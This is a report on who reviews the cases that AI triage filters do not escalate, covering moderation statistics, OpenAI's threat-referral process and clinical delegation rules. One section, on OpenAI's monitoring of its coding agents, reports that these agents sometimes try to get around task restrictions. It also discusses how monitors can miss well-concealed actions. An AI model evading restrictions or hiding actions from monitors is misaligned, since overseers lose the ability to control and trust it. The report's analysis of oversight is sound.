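# Who should review the cases an AI filter does not escalate

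## What happens to a case that an automated filter does not escalate?

Automated triage means using software to decide which cases a qualified person will look at. Organisations use it when cases arrive faster than their experts can read them, as patient messages may in a large clinic and posts do on a social network. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) collected 375 million public tweets from a single day in September 2022, more than any company could have had specialists read.

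The software that sorts cases is usually a classifier, a model that assigns each case a category or a score. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, describes its classifier for suicide and self-harm as a small AI model that scans the content of active conversations. In a triage system, the classifier acts as a filter. It escalates some cases, sending them to the expert tier, the reviewers qualified to make the final judgement on a serious case. All other cases form the remainder. Some of these are missed cases, which are serious but scored too low to be escalated.

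### From score to outcome

The social network Bluesky publishes a log of its moderation labels, which outsiders can use to reconstruct how its filter works. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) does this for the labels of 2025. Suppose somebody posts a photograph that shows self-harm. Bluesky's software sends the image to a commercial service, Hive, which returns about a hundred scores between 0 and 1, one for each visual concept. A program called Automod compares some of those scores with fixed thresholds. If the self-harm score reaches 0.96, the post gets a self-harm label, typically within about ten seconds, and by default viewers see a warning before the image. If the score is 0.95 and no other rule applies, Automod does nothing, and the post appears without a label or warning.

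On Bluesky a high score leads straight to a label, where in a triage system it would lead to an expert. What happens below the threshold is the same in both. (Bluesky released these rules in 2024 and may have changed them since, but when Singh and colleagues ran 336 labelled posts through them, the rules flagged 311.)

To find out why the software misses unsafe posts, Singh and colleagues searched for unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones, and found 36 that they judged unsafe. In 22 of these, a relevant score had reached at least 0.55 but stayed under the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught them but also produced more false alarms. Hive had given the other 14 high scores, but on concepts that Automod's rules do not cover, so adjusting the existing thresholds would not have helped.

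An automated system may register high uncertainty about a case and still process it without human review, unless somebody has built an explicit mechanism for handing the case over. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, lists the belief that systems will pass difficult cases to people among several flawed assumptions about automated decisions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A system can also miss a case without registering any uncertainty, because a harmful case with a very low score looks the same, by score, as the harmless cases around it.

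### Closed, passed down or sampled

Once a case is in the remainder, one of three things happens to it.

The system may close the case without a human ever seeing it. This is what usually happens to a Bluesky post that nobody reports, since moderators there usually see only what users report or software flags. Some designs close cases at both ends of the scoring scale. *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval* (2026) sets two thresholds for sorting legal clauses, and people review only the narrow band between them. In one version, the software decided 98.6% of the test examples without human review and got 1.2% of those wrong.

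The case may instead go to a lower tier of staff, who have less training or authority than the experts. In a clinic, doctors might take the messages that the filter marks as urgent while an assistant answers the rest. Somebody then reads every case, but they may not recognise what the filter missed, because a message that misleads software may also mislead an inexperienced reader.

The remaining possibility is a sample audit, in which the system closes the cases it does not escalate and a reviewer checks some of them afterwards. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) describes this arrangement for appeals against health insurers that have refused to cover a treatment. The software classed five of eleven test cases as clear enough to go ahead without prior review, and these entered a queue from which people sample 10%. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making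 (ADM)* (2026) also gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate, and says the sample should include both positive and negative outcomes. This matters because an auditor who samples only escalated cases will never find one the filter missed.

*Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) suggests evaluating a future system that divides the review of patient messages between models and people. When models agree that a patient needs only self-care, the system might accept that answer, subject to audit. People would still review every message labeled urgent or emergency. According to the paper, none of the models it tested is ready to triage patients alone.

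A sampling audit can also run with very little human reading. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) describes a method that draws a random sample each day from what a platform's users viewed. A language model labels the sample and is checked against items with known answers.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) used both software and clinicians to check 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. A second model screened each conversation four times. Where it flagged signs of suicide risk or self-injury and Ash's own safety classifier had not, two licensed clinical psychologists read the conversation. They found three mentions of self-injury that had drawn no crisis response, and no such case of suicide risk. The result is encouraging, though four of the six authors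 work for the company that makes Ash. The count is also a minimum, as the study says. No psychologist read the conversations that neither Ash's classifier nor the second model flagged, and in half of the sample the psychologists read only those the second model had flagged in at least three of its four runs.

An organisation could describe any of these arrangements as "human oversight". The EDPS defines the term as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene, and it accepts that human judgement may enter at the design stage, in real time or in a later audit. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of an AI system, and divides it into several layers. Someone in the real-time layer corrects individual outputs, while someone in the systemic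 layer, often a developer, may watch only aggregate figures. On this account, a nurse who reads every unescalated message, an auditor who reads one in ten and an engineer who reads none but looks at a weekly chart are all providing oversight.

The older phrase "human in the loop" is not much more precise. The European Commission's ethics guidelines, as quoted in Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, define it as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system", but that capability can go unused. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of human control where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. A more informative description would give the share of unescalated cases that a person reads and that person's qualifications.

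### Four measures

Prevalence is the share of all incoming cases that are serious. Sensitivity is the share of serious cases that the filter escalates (computer scientists call it recall). Specificity is the share of harmless cases that the filter leaves unescalated. All three go into a fourth number, the miss rate of the remainder, which is the share of unescalated cases that are in fact serious:

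miss rate of the remainder = prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ share of cases not escalated

The top of the fraction counts the missed cases as a share of everything that came in. Dividing by the size of the remainder turns this into a share of the remainder alone. Specificity comes in through the divisor, because the remainder consists of the missed cases plus all the harmless cases that the filter left alone:

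share not escalated = prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

If a label counts as escalation, the formula can be tried on data from Bluesky. Singh and colleagues drew 1,000 random posts and judged 27 of them unsafe. Bluesky had labelled 6 of the 27 and nothing else in the sample, which left 994 posts unlabelled. Prevalence was therefore 2.7% and sensitivity 22%. The formula gives the share of unlabelled posts that were unsafe as 0.027 × 0.778 ÷ 0.994, or 2.1%, which matches the direct count of 21 missed posts in 994. The sensitivity is a rough figure because it is based on only 27 unsafe posts, and "unsafe" covered rudeness and nudity as well as threats. The software caught 6 of the 10 unsafe posts in the categories it handles, but none of the 17 in other categories, where labelling depends mostly on human moderators, had a label.

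Tonneau and colleagues had native speakers annotate 540,000 tweets and estimated that 0.29% were hateful and 0.025% violently hateful. When they ranked tweets by a classifier's score, the top 3.2% contained about half of the hateful ones. If moderators read only that 3.2%, sensitivity would be about 50%, and the miss rate among the unread tweets would be 0.0029 × 0.5 ÷ 0.968, or roughly one hateful tweet in every 670.

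Harmful posts would therefore be about fourteen times rarer in the Twitter remainder than in Bluesky's, even though the Twitter filter would still miss half of the hateful tweets. Most of the gap comes from prevalence, since hateful tweets were about nine times rarer in the Twitter sample than unsafe posts were in the Bluesky sample. A low share of harmful posts in the remainder may mean that the filter is good, or only that there was little to find. Prevalence distorts overall accuracy even more. If one case in 1,000 is serious, a filter that escalates nothing is right 99.9% of the time.

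### A million conversations

The figures in this example are invented, except those attributed to OpenAI. A chatbot company handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are serious. Its filter has 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

One in 1,000 is at least a plausible order of magnitude. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. These are shares of users and messages, so neither converts directly into a share of conversations.

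The filter sorts the million like this:

| | Serious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 950 | 19,980 | 20,930 |
| Remainder | 50 | 979,020 | 979,070 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Most conversations in the experts' queue are false alarms, and only one in 22 is serious. This is normal when screening for something rare. OpenAI compares it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

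For the remainder, the formula gives 0.001 × 0.05 ÷ 0.97907, or about one serious conversation in 19,600 (0.005%). On average, a conversation in the remainder is about 20 times less likely to be serious than one picked at random from all incoming conversations. But the remainder contains all 50 serious conversations that the filter missed, and no reviewer will see them if the company closes it unread.

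People make mistakes too, so the filter's 95% is not the performance of the whole system. Say that experts recognise 90% of the serious cases they see, and that the lower tier recognises 50%. The experts then catch 855 of their 950, and the lower tier catches 25 of its 50. The share of serious cases that the system catches is

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.88

or 88%. With no lower tier the figure would be 85.5%. The experts, meanwhile, overlook 95 serious cases that were sitting in front of them, nearly twice as many as the filter left in the remainder. If better training or more time raised their recognition rate from 90% to 93%, that alone would catch about 28 more people in trouble, slightly more than the entire lower tier does.

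The lower tier also takes a lot of staff time. At one minute a case, which is quick for a long conversation, its staff spend about 16,300 hours on the remainder, or roughly 650 hours for each serious case they catch. At the same pace, the experts spend about 350 hours in all and catch a serious case every 25 minutes. A full-time reader in the lower tier would see a serious conversation about once every eight weeks and would fail to recognise half of them.

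The 50% is the least certain number in the example, because it describes how well people do on the cases the filter missed. If the true figure were 20%, the lower tier would catch 10 cases and the whole system would catch 86.5%. At 80%, the lower tier would catch 40 and the whole system 89.5%. The 16,300 hours would not change.

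## Who reviews flagged and unflagged cases at AI companies today?

In the invented example, every escalated conversation went straight to an expert, but OpenAI puts other staff between its filter and its experts. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 28 April 2026) describes the process for threats of violence.

### From flag to police

If a ChatGPT user spends several evenings writing about attacking a former workplace, software examines the conversation first. OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. These tools analyze both what the user writes and how they behave.

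A message that seems harmless by itself may be alarming as part of a long exchange. OpenAI makes this point about ChatGPT's own responses, but it applies to detection too. If a filter scored each message separately, it could fail to escalate any of the messages that together reveal a harmful plan.

If the software flags the conversation, a human reviewer examines the flagged passage, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can then dismiss the case, give it low priority, find that the user has broken the rules, or pass it on for closer review. OpenAI bans users for serious violations, and banned users can appeal.

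OpenAI conducts in-depth investigations of the limited subset of cases with signs of serious real-world harm, and rates their overall risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess the difficult cases. If a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

| Stage | Who acts | Stated preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software | Not applicable |
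| First review | Human reviewers | "trained on our policies and protocols" |
| In-depth investigation | Staff whose profession OpenAI does not give | "additional context and expertise", not specified |
| Difficult cases | Mental health and behavioural experts, who assist | A professional field, but no particular licence or degree |

Only the experts have a stated professional background. Someone who knows the policies well can tell whether a user has broken them, but predicting whether that user will attack anyone takes different knowledge. The first reviewers still have to make at least a preliminary prediction, because OpenAI says their review should settle, among other things, whether a user "may carry out an act of violence."

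The experts' influence also depends on which cases reach them. If staff at the earlier stages decide which cases are difficult enough to pass on, the experts can correct judgements those staff were unsure of, but not mistakes they made confidently. The first reviewers therefore act as a second filter with its own sensitivity. If the software, the first reviewers and the investigators each passed on 90% of the serious cases they received, only 73% would get through all three stages (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

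An earlier statement, OpenAI's *helping people when they need it most*, similarly describes the first human tier as "a small team trained on our usage policies" with the power to ban accounts. The size of that team matters as much as its training, because flagging an imminent threat doesn't protect anyone if the review comes too late. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

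### Self-harm takes another route

In that earlier statement, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Under the April 2026 process, ChatGPT itself responds to a person in distress by offering local crisis resources, encouraging them to contact a professional or someone they trust, and, in the most serious cases, directing them to emergency help.

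When a parent has linked their account to a teenager's, OpenAI may notify the parent if software and human reviewers detect possible signs that the teenager is in acute distress. The parent receives only the information needed to keep the teenager safe. In April OpenAI also promised a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact to receive notifications.

In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Even with accurate tools, they would have found a suicidal conversation only by accident. Bluesky's software similarly missed unsafe images that scored high on concepts its rules did not cover.

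### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account, and the company sent it to human reviewers to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether OpenAI should tell the police. They found a violation, and OpenAI banned the account. They did not find "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral, so OpenAI did not tell the police.

About eight months later, in February 2026, a mass shooting took place in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), police alleged that the 18-year-old account holder killed eight people and injured about 25 before taking her own life.

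OpenAI explained its decision in a letter of 26 February to Canada's minister for AI. In it, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, says the company would refer the same account to the police if the company discovered it today.

The filter flagged that account. In the invented example, the case would count among the 95 serious conversations that experts overlooked, rather than the 50 that the filter missed. Neither a more sensitive filter nor a second reader for unflagged cases would have helped, because the account had already reached the people who could have called the police.

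It is harder to tell whether the human reviewers misjudged the conversations or correctly applied a bad rule. O'Leary describes two changes to the process. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, which would matter if the reviewers had lacked expertise. The criteria are also more flexible, to allow for a dangerous user who never discusses the target, means and timing of an attack. That would matter if the reviewers had correctly followed criteria that were too narrow, in which case even a psychiatrist might have made the same decision. OpenAI says it would now refer the account, but because it made both changes, that does not show which one was needed.

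Hindsight also makes the decision look easier than it was. The reviewers did not know which of the users who wrote about violence would commit it. A fair test of their judgement would include the other users they chose not to report. The letter does not claim that a referral would have prevented the shooting.

O'Leary writes that OpenAI had brought in mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months" earlier to help refine the criteria, so that work began before the letter and probably before the shooting. She does not mention anyone reviewing the accounts it had banned under the old criteria. When a company loosens its threshold for referral, the change protects people only from users the software flags afterwards, unless the company also applies the new threshold to closed cases. It could start with those its reviewers found hardest.

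OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who return under new accounts also failed to stop this user from having a second one. The company found that account only after the suspect's name became public, and then gave it to the police. The letter does not describe what the user wrote there, so readers cannot tell whether it contained a warning that the first account lacked.

O'Leary promised the Canadian government that OpenAI would strengthen its referral criteria with advice from Canadian officials and experts, set up a direct contact with Canadian police, improve its detection of returning users and periodically assess the thresholds in its automated systems. The change to the referral criteria most directly addresses what went wrong with the original account. The threshold assessments concern the cases the filter does not escalate, although the filter's threshold was not the obstacle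 in June 2025.

### Two hundred referrals

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter. OpenAI also did not say how many referrals concerned threats to particular people, which countries received them or how many led to arrests.

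ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. Even if it had only 200 million, 200 referrals in three months would be one per million users. The rate could be this low because credible threats are very rare, because reviewers still apply a high threshold, or because the filter misses most credible threats. The total could rise next quarter because the process improved or because more people made threats. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need to know at least how many cases the software flagged and how many of those each tier of human reviewers closed.

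OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation that the company sent in the first half of 2026 to the CyberTipline, the reporting service of the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. That is roughly 300 times as many per quarter as the referrals for violence. Software can match a known illegal image against a list, but a reviewer has to judge whether somebody who writes about killing a colleague means it.

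According to the same page, governments made 620 requests to OpenAI in those six months for user data other than content, 146 for content and 28 in emergencies. These figures show how often information left the company, but not how often its reviewers closed a dangerous case.

OpenAI linked to two news stories as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plans. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other was about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI about the farmer, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He spent 54 days in custody and left on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. If he served those days in one stretch, he was arrested around 20 June, so OpenAI's tip came before the quarter that the story was meant to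 illustrate.

The farmer's lawyer denies that the farmer is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the police saw less of the conversation than OpenAI's reviewers, who read flagged material in context. Without the replies, it is hard to tell whether the user or the chatbot first raised an idea, or whether the conversation was fiction.

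In the October announcement, OpenAI also promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026 and discuss violence prevention and how well the safeguards work. It will include anonymised examples and "relevant data". Rijo notes that OpenAI has not listed the measures it will publish, and that its promise to share "meaningful findings" lets the company decide which findings are meaningful.

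*OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically, without a reviewer, when the chat shows signs that the user is fixating on violence. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the user's account. Ending the chat stops ChatGPT from contributing to a plan, but the user may still be dangerous, and no person will review the warning sign unless the software also sends the conversation to one.

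### Watching the company's own agents

OpenAI runs another filter over the coding agents that write and run software for its employees. These agents sometimes try to get around restrictions that block a task. The filter, which OpenAI described in March 2026, is a language model that reads each session, including the agent's written reasoning, and passes the more serious cases to people.

The monitor sent human reviewers about 1,000 sessions out of tens of millions. If the total was 20 million, reviewers saw one in 20,000. The arrangement therefore depends on how well the monitor picks those sessions.

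OpenAI had one independent check on what its monitor missed, which was misbehaviour that employees had reported. The monitor had flagged every case they reported, along with others they had not. This is useful evidence, since reports that do not depend on the monitor can help estimate how much it misses. But employees can report only what they notice, so the comparison would not reveal an agent that concealed its actions well enough to fool both the employee and the monitor.

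The system has since gained more layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (late October 2026) describes four automated ones. First, activation probes look for warning signs in a model's internal computations. Then a model reviews the activity, an AI agent investigates, and a further automated investigation follows before humans respond. More layers don't necessarily give the people at the end better cases, because any layer that can dismiss cases may dismiss a serious one.

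OpenAI evaluates this system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, deliberate attempts to defeat it and audits of current internal traffic. METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI systems, also tested it in a pilot exercise and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The following month, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

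Even with better detection, people still have to decide how to respond to an alert. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in a test, and on-call staff judged there was no need to stop it, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

### Who reads the conversations that nobody flags?

People at OpenAI do read some ordinary ChatGPT conversations, but they do so to improve the company's models, according to leaked documents described in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026). *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that hundreds of contractors do this work.

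Such readers could come across a missed case without looking for one. Suppose a contractor reads 100 randomly chosen conversations a day and, as in the invented example, one in 1,000 is serious. The contractor would then see a serious conversation about once every two working weeks. If contractors could report these conversations, and somebody compared the reports with the filter's flags, OpenAI would get a rough check on its filter from work it already pays for. The contractors would need some training to recognise serious cases, and OpenAI would need to know how it had selected the conversations.

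A chatbot company needs a check on unflagged cases more than a social network does. On Bluesky, a user who sees a threat the filter missed can report it. No other user sees a private conversation with ChatGPT, so if the filter misses a threat there, the only person who could report it may be the one making it.

The Ash study came closer to a deliberate search for missed cases, and its case reviewers were licensed clinical psychologists. OpenAI does not claim that its first reviewers have this qualification.

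The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest social platforms to publish how many moderators they have for each EU language, along with the moderators' qualifications and training. Comparable figures would make OpenAI's description of its review process much easier to assess. Its April account does not say how many reviewers there are, what languages they read, how long they spend on a case, or whether they are employees or contractors. It also omits the share of flags they dismiss, how often two reviewers agree, and how often an appeal overturns a ban.

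The largest omission is that neither the April account nor O'Leary's letter mentions an audit of ChatGPT in which qualified people read a sample of unflagged conversations and count the threats the software missed. OpenAI does list audits of current traffic among the checks on its internal agents. Without a comparable audit of ChatGPT, OpenAI would find it difficult to keep the letter's promise to assess the automated thresholds. Reviewers can learn from flagged cases how many false alarms a higher threshold would avoid, but somebody has to read conversations below the current threshold to learn what a lower one would catch.

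## What do clinical rules say about giving a case to someone less qualified?

OpenAI largely decides for itself who may close a flagged conversation and what that person must know, but hospitals have less freedom. Laws, regulators and employers determine each profession's scope of practice, meaning the tasks it may perform. A clinician who wants a colleague to do something outside that colleague's usual role must delegate the task, and remains responsible for the decision to delegate it.

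These rules address what must be true of a case, and of the person who receives it, before an expert can safely hand it over. They were written for nurses and doctors, not software, but the same question arises in any triage system.

### The five rights of delegation

*National Guidelines for Nursing Delegation* (2019) gives American nurses detailed guidance on assigning work to someone less qualified. It comes from the American Nurses Association (ANA), a professional body, and the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), which brings together the boards that license nurses. The guidelines apply where a state's nursing law doesn't address the question. Employers may set stricter limits than the law, but not looser ones.

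Suppose a nurse wants an assistant to measure a patient's blood sugar, which the assistant does not ordinarily do. The nurse has to satisfy five conditions, called the five rights of delegation:

- Right task: the job description or the employer's written policies cover the activity and set its limits.
- Right circumstance: the patient is stable. If that changes, the assistant tells the nurse, who reassesses both the patient and the delegation.
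- Right person: the assistant has the skills and knowledge for this activity. The nurse, the employer and the assistant all share responsibility for making sure of it.
- Right directions and communication: the nurse gives instructions for this particular patient, including what to measure and when to report back. The assistant has to accept the task and may not change how it is done without asking.
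- Right supervision and evaluation: the nurse monitors the work, stays available to step in, follows up afterwards and evaluates how the patient fared.

The employer does much of the work. A senior nurse decides which tasks staff may delegate, to whom and under what circumstances, and the written policy should also list the tasks they may not delegate. The employer trains each person given a task, tests their competence at that task instead of relying on their job title alone, records the results and retests them periodically. By this standard, training OpenAI's first reviewers on its policies would not be enough unless somebody also tested how well they recognise dangerous conversations.

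ANA and NCSBN also expect assistants to turn down tasks they do not perform often enough to do safely. This is a problem for anyone who reads the cases a filter does not escalate. In the invented example, a full-time reader in the lower tier saw a serious conversation only about once every eight weeks, and so got almost no practice at recognising one.

### Judgement stays with the nurse

Under the US guidelines, a nurse may not delegate clinical reasoning, nursing judgement or critical decision-making. For example, an assistant can measure a patient's blood sugar, but the nurse must interpret the result.

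British nurses divide work in a similar way. *The nurse's legal duty to safely delegate tasks*, an article in the *British Journal of Nursing*, applies this division to the National Early Warning Score, a chart of vital signs that helps hospital staff notice when a patient is getting worse. An assistant may record the readings, but the registered nurse must interpret them and act if necessary. If the nurse never interprets them and the patient is harmed, a court could find the nurse negligent.

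The ban on delegating judgement makes it difficult to give assistants the cases a filter does not escalate. For example, an assistant at a clinic might answer the messages that the filter has not marked as urgent, including one from a patient who has been unusually tired since changing her tablets. If the assistant has to decide whether the tiredness is harmless, the clinic has delegated judgement, even if the message looks routine.

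The clinic could give the assistant a list of words and symptoms and have them pass on any message that contains one. The assistant would then reliably apply someone else's judgement, as long as the list was good. But the list would probably resemble what the software already looks for, so the assistant would tend to miss the same messages as the software. Alternatively, the clinic could give the messages to a registered nurse, who has the training and the licence to judge them. That costs more, and the lower tier of reviewers would no longer be much less qualified than the upper tier.

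Calling the work an "assignment" or a "handoff" instead of delegation does not help the clinic much. ANA and NCSBN use "assignment" for routine work that a person's basic training covers, and an assistant's basic training does not cover deciding which symptoms are harmless. They use "handoff" for the transfer of a patient between licensed clinicians, and an assistant is not a licensed clinician.

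### Who answers for a missed case?

Suppose the assistant closed the tired patient's message, and she turns out to have a dangerous reaction to the tablets. Under the US guidelines, the nurse who delegated the task remains accountable for the patient overall. The assistant is responsible for carrying out the task correctly, and was not allowed to pass it on to anyone else.

Doctors in the UK follow different guidance, *Delegation and referral*, which took effect on 30 January 2024. It comes from the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors and, since December 2024, physician assistants. The guidance defines delegation as asking a colleague to take responsibility for care or treatment on the doctor's behalf, and it does not ban delegating judgement. The doctor must be confident that the colleague has the necessary knowledge, skills and training, or will have adequate supervision.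 The doctor must also give clear instructions, and should check that the colleague understands when to ask someone more experienced.

A doctor who delegates is accountable for the decision to delegate, the instructions and the steps taken to keep the patient safe. The consultant in charge remains accountable for the patient's overall management. But a doctor who has followed the guidance is not accountable for what the colleague then does or fails to do. Pulse Today reports that the GMC repeated this point about physician assistants in a letter to health service leaders.

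If a doctor gave the tired patient's message to a well-trained colleague with clear instructions, the colleague would be responsible for missing the reaction. But the doctor would be responsible for delegating the message without good reason to think the colleague could recognise a reaction. In a triage system, responsibility for the equivalent failure would fall on whoever decided that the lower tier was competent to read the cases that were not escalated.

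The Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC) regulates nurses and midwives in the UK. Its definition of delegation, which the Royal College of Nursing (RCN) quotes, is closer to the American one: giving a competent person the authority to perform a specific task in a specified situation. NIPEC, a public body for nursing in Northern Ireland, says the NMC requires nurses to delegate only to competent people, ensure appropriate supervision and support, and confirm that the care meets the required standard. These duties may change because the NMC is reconsidering delegation in a review of its professional code.

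The duty to confirm the outcome of a delegated task matters most for the cases a filter does not escalate. The GMC asks doctors to make sure beforehand that a colleague understands the task. The NMC and the US guidelines also require the nurse to check the outcome afterwards. If a clinic's assistants closed hundreds of messages a day and its nurses read none of them, the clinic would struggle to show that the nurses had confirmed the outcomes.

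People who accept a task have duties too. The extracts from *Good medical practice* that the GMC publishes with its guidance say that a doctor who doubts they can do a task safely must seek help, even after agreeing to do it alone. As with OpenAI's first reviewers, this does not prevent mistakes that people make confidently.

### Triage does not count as an examination

In American emergency departments, federal law separates deciding who is seen first from deciding who is seriously ill. The Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA) of 1986 covers hospitals that take part in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Its implementing regulation, *Special responsibilities of Medicare hospitals in emergency cases* (eCFR, as of July 2026), requires these hospitals to give a medical screening examination to anyone who comes to the emergency department and asks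 for treatment, to determine whether they have an emergency medical condition.

Suppose a man arrives with what he thinks is indigestion, and a triage nurse takes his pulse, asks a few questions and puts him near the back of the queue. According to the guidelines of CMS, the federal agency that enforces the regulation, triage determines when a doctor or other qualified person will see the patient. Triage is typically only the first step of the screening examination and does not replace it. The examination has to continue until staff can tell "with reasonable clinical confidence" whether there is an emergency. Some patients need only a brief history and physical examination, while others need laboratory tests or a scan.

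A patient with a low triage priority therefore waits longer, but a qualified person still examines them, whereas a system that closes unescalated cases unread gives low-scoring cases no human review.

The regulation allows less screening in plainly minor cases. If someone asks to have stitches taken out, and it is clear from the request that there is no emergency, the hospital need only do the screening appropriate for anyone who came in with that request. The screening may be very short, but it must still establish that the person does not have an emergency condition.

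The law treats a woman with contractions as being in true labour unless a doctor, a certified nurse-midwife or another qualified person has observed her for a reasonable time and certified that she is not. An AI filter usually has the opposite default, treating a case as not serious unless something indicates that it is.

EMTALA does not require the examiner to be a doctor. Each hospital decides who is qualified and records this in its bylaws or its rules and regulations. CMS expects the hospital's governing body to approve the document, and does not accept informal appointments that could frequently change. A federal rule, reproduced by the California Hospital Association, also lets registered nurses with training and experience in emergency care conduct specific screening examinations at critical access hospitals, which are small rural hospitals. The nurse must be on site and immediately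 available, and the patient's request must fall within a nurse's scope of practice.

This is a useful model for specifying a lower tier, because it lets the institution choose the credential but requires it to put that choice in writing. It is weaker as evidence about triage. Congress passed EMTALA mainly to stop hospitals from turning away patients who could not pay, not because researchers had measured how many emergencies triage nurses miss. A missed emergency also does not always break the law. CMS does not count a misdiagnosis as a screening violation if the hospital used all its resources, although a bad outcome may prompt a closer investigation.

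Hospitals must also keep a central log of everyone who comes to the emergency department seeking help, including those they treat and discharge. CMS tells its inspectors to review at least six months of the log and look for gaps. An inspector can therefore start with the people the hospital sent home.

### The Leng Review and patients without a diagnosis

England has spent more than a year trying to define which new patients a less-trained clinician may see. Physician associates, whom the National Health Service (NHS) now calls physician assistants, train for much less time than doctors and work under their supervision. In autumn 2024, after a bitter dispute over their role, the health secretary commissioned an independent review. *The Leng review* (Leng, 2025) recommended that physician assistants should not see "undifferentiated patients except within clearly defined national clinical protocols".

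*PAs' work in radiology defined in draft guidance by college* (Waters, 2026) defines an undifferentiated patient as someone with new signs and symptoms whom nobody has clinically assessed. Leng found that the safety concerns people raised about physician assistants were almost always about making a diagnosis and choosing the first treatment. A doctor's broader training helps most at this stage, when the risk of missing an unusual disease is highest and a wrong first diagnosis can lead to entirely the wrong care.

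Leng describes research on the safety of physician assistants as limited and generally of low quality, with little attempt to account for differences between patients or in supervision. In general practice, there was no compelling evidence that physician assistants were safe or that they were unsafe. In hospitals, they appeared more often than expected in coroners' reports aimed at preventing future deaths, but less often in records of "never events" (serious errors that should be preventable). The recommendation is therefore based more on an argument about where inexperience is most dangerous than on a measured difference in errors.

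Leng made an exception for adults whom triage had identified as having minor ailments. Physician assistants could see them under protocols agreed with the medical colleges for emergency medicine and general practice. In this report's terms, physician assistants could receive part of the remainder, but only after someone else had sorted the cases and only with written instructions.

NHS England acted on the prohibition on 16 July 2025, the day the review came out. Its *Response to the recommendations of the Independent Review of Physician Associates* (2025) told employers that physician assistants must not triage patients or see undifferentiated ones. But the exception depended on national protocols that did not yet exist, as SSLMCs, which represents general practitioners (GPs), told its members.

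A draft protocol by Leng followed in October 2026. It would let physician assistants see undifferentiated patients if they work in a consultant-led team and a doctor makes the final diagnosis, according to Pye (2026), in *BMA criticises proposals for PAs to see some undifferentiated patients*. An opponent, the Doctors' Association UK (DAUK, 2026), gives the most detailed description. In general practice, physician assistants could see patients with minor ailments after triage. A supervising GP would review the patient list and stay on site. The finished protocol would be advisory and would create no directly enforceable legal duties.

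The doctors' union, the British Medical Association (BMA), rejects the draft and wants physician assistants to see no undifferentiated patients. The Royal College of Radiologists takes the same position for its own field, and Waters describes its draft guidance, which would bar physician assistants from assessing patients with new symptoms. Pye (2026) reports in *PA consultation 'lacks transparency' as stakeholders remain unpublished, says BMA* that the government's consultation was still open on 4 December 2026. The health department had approached 84 organisations and refused to name them.

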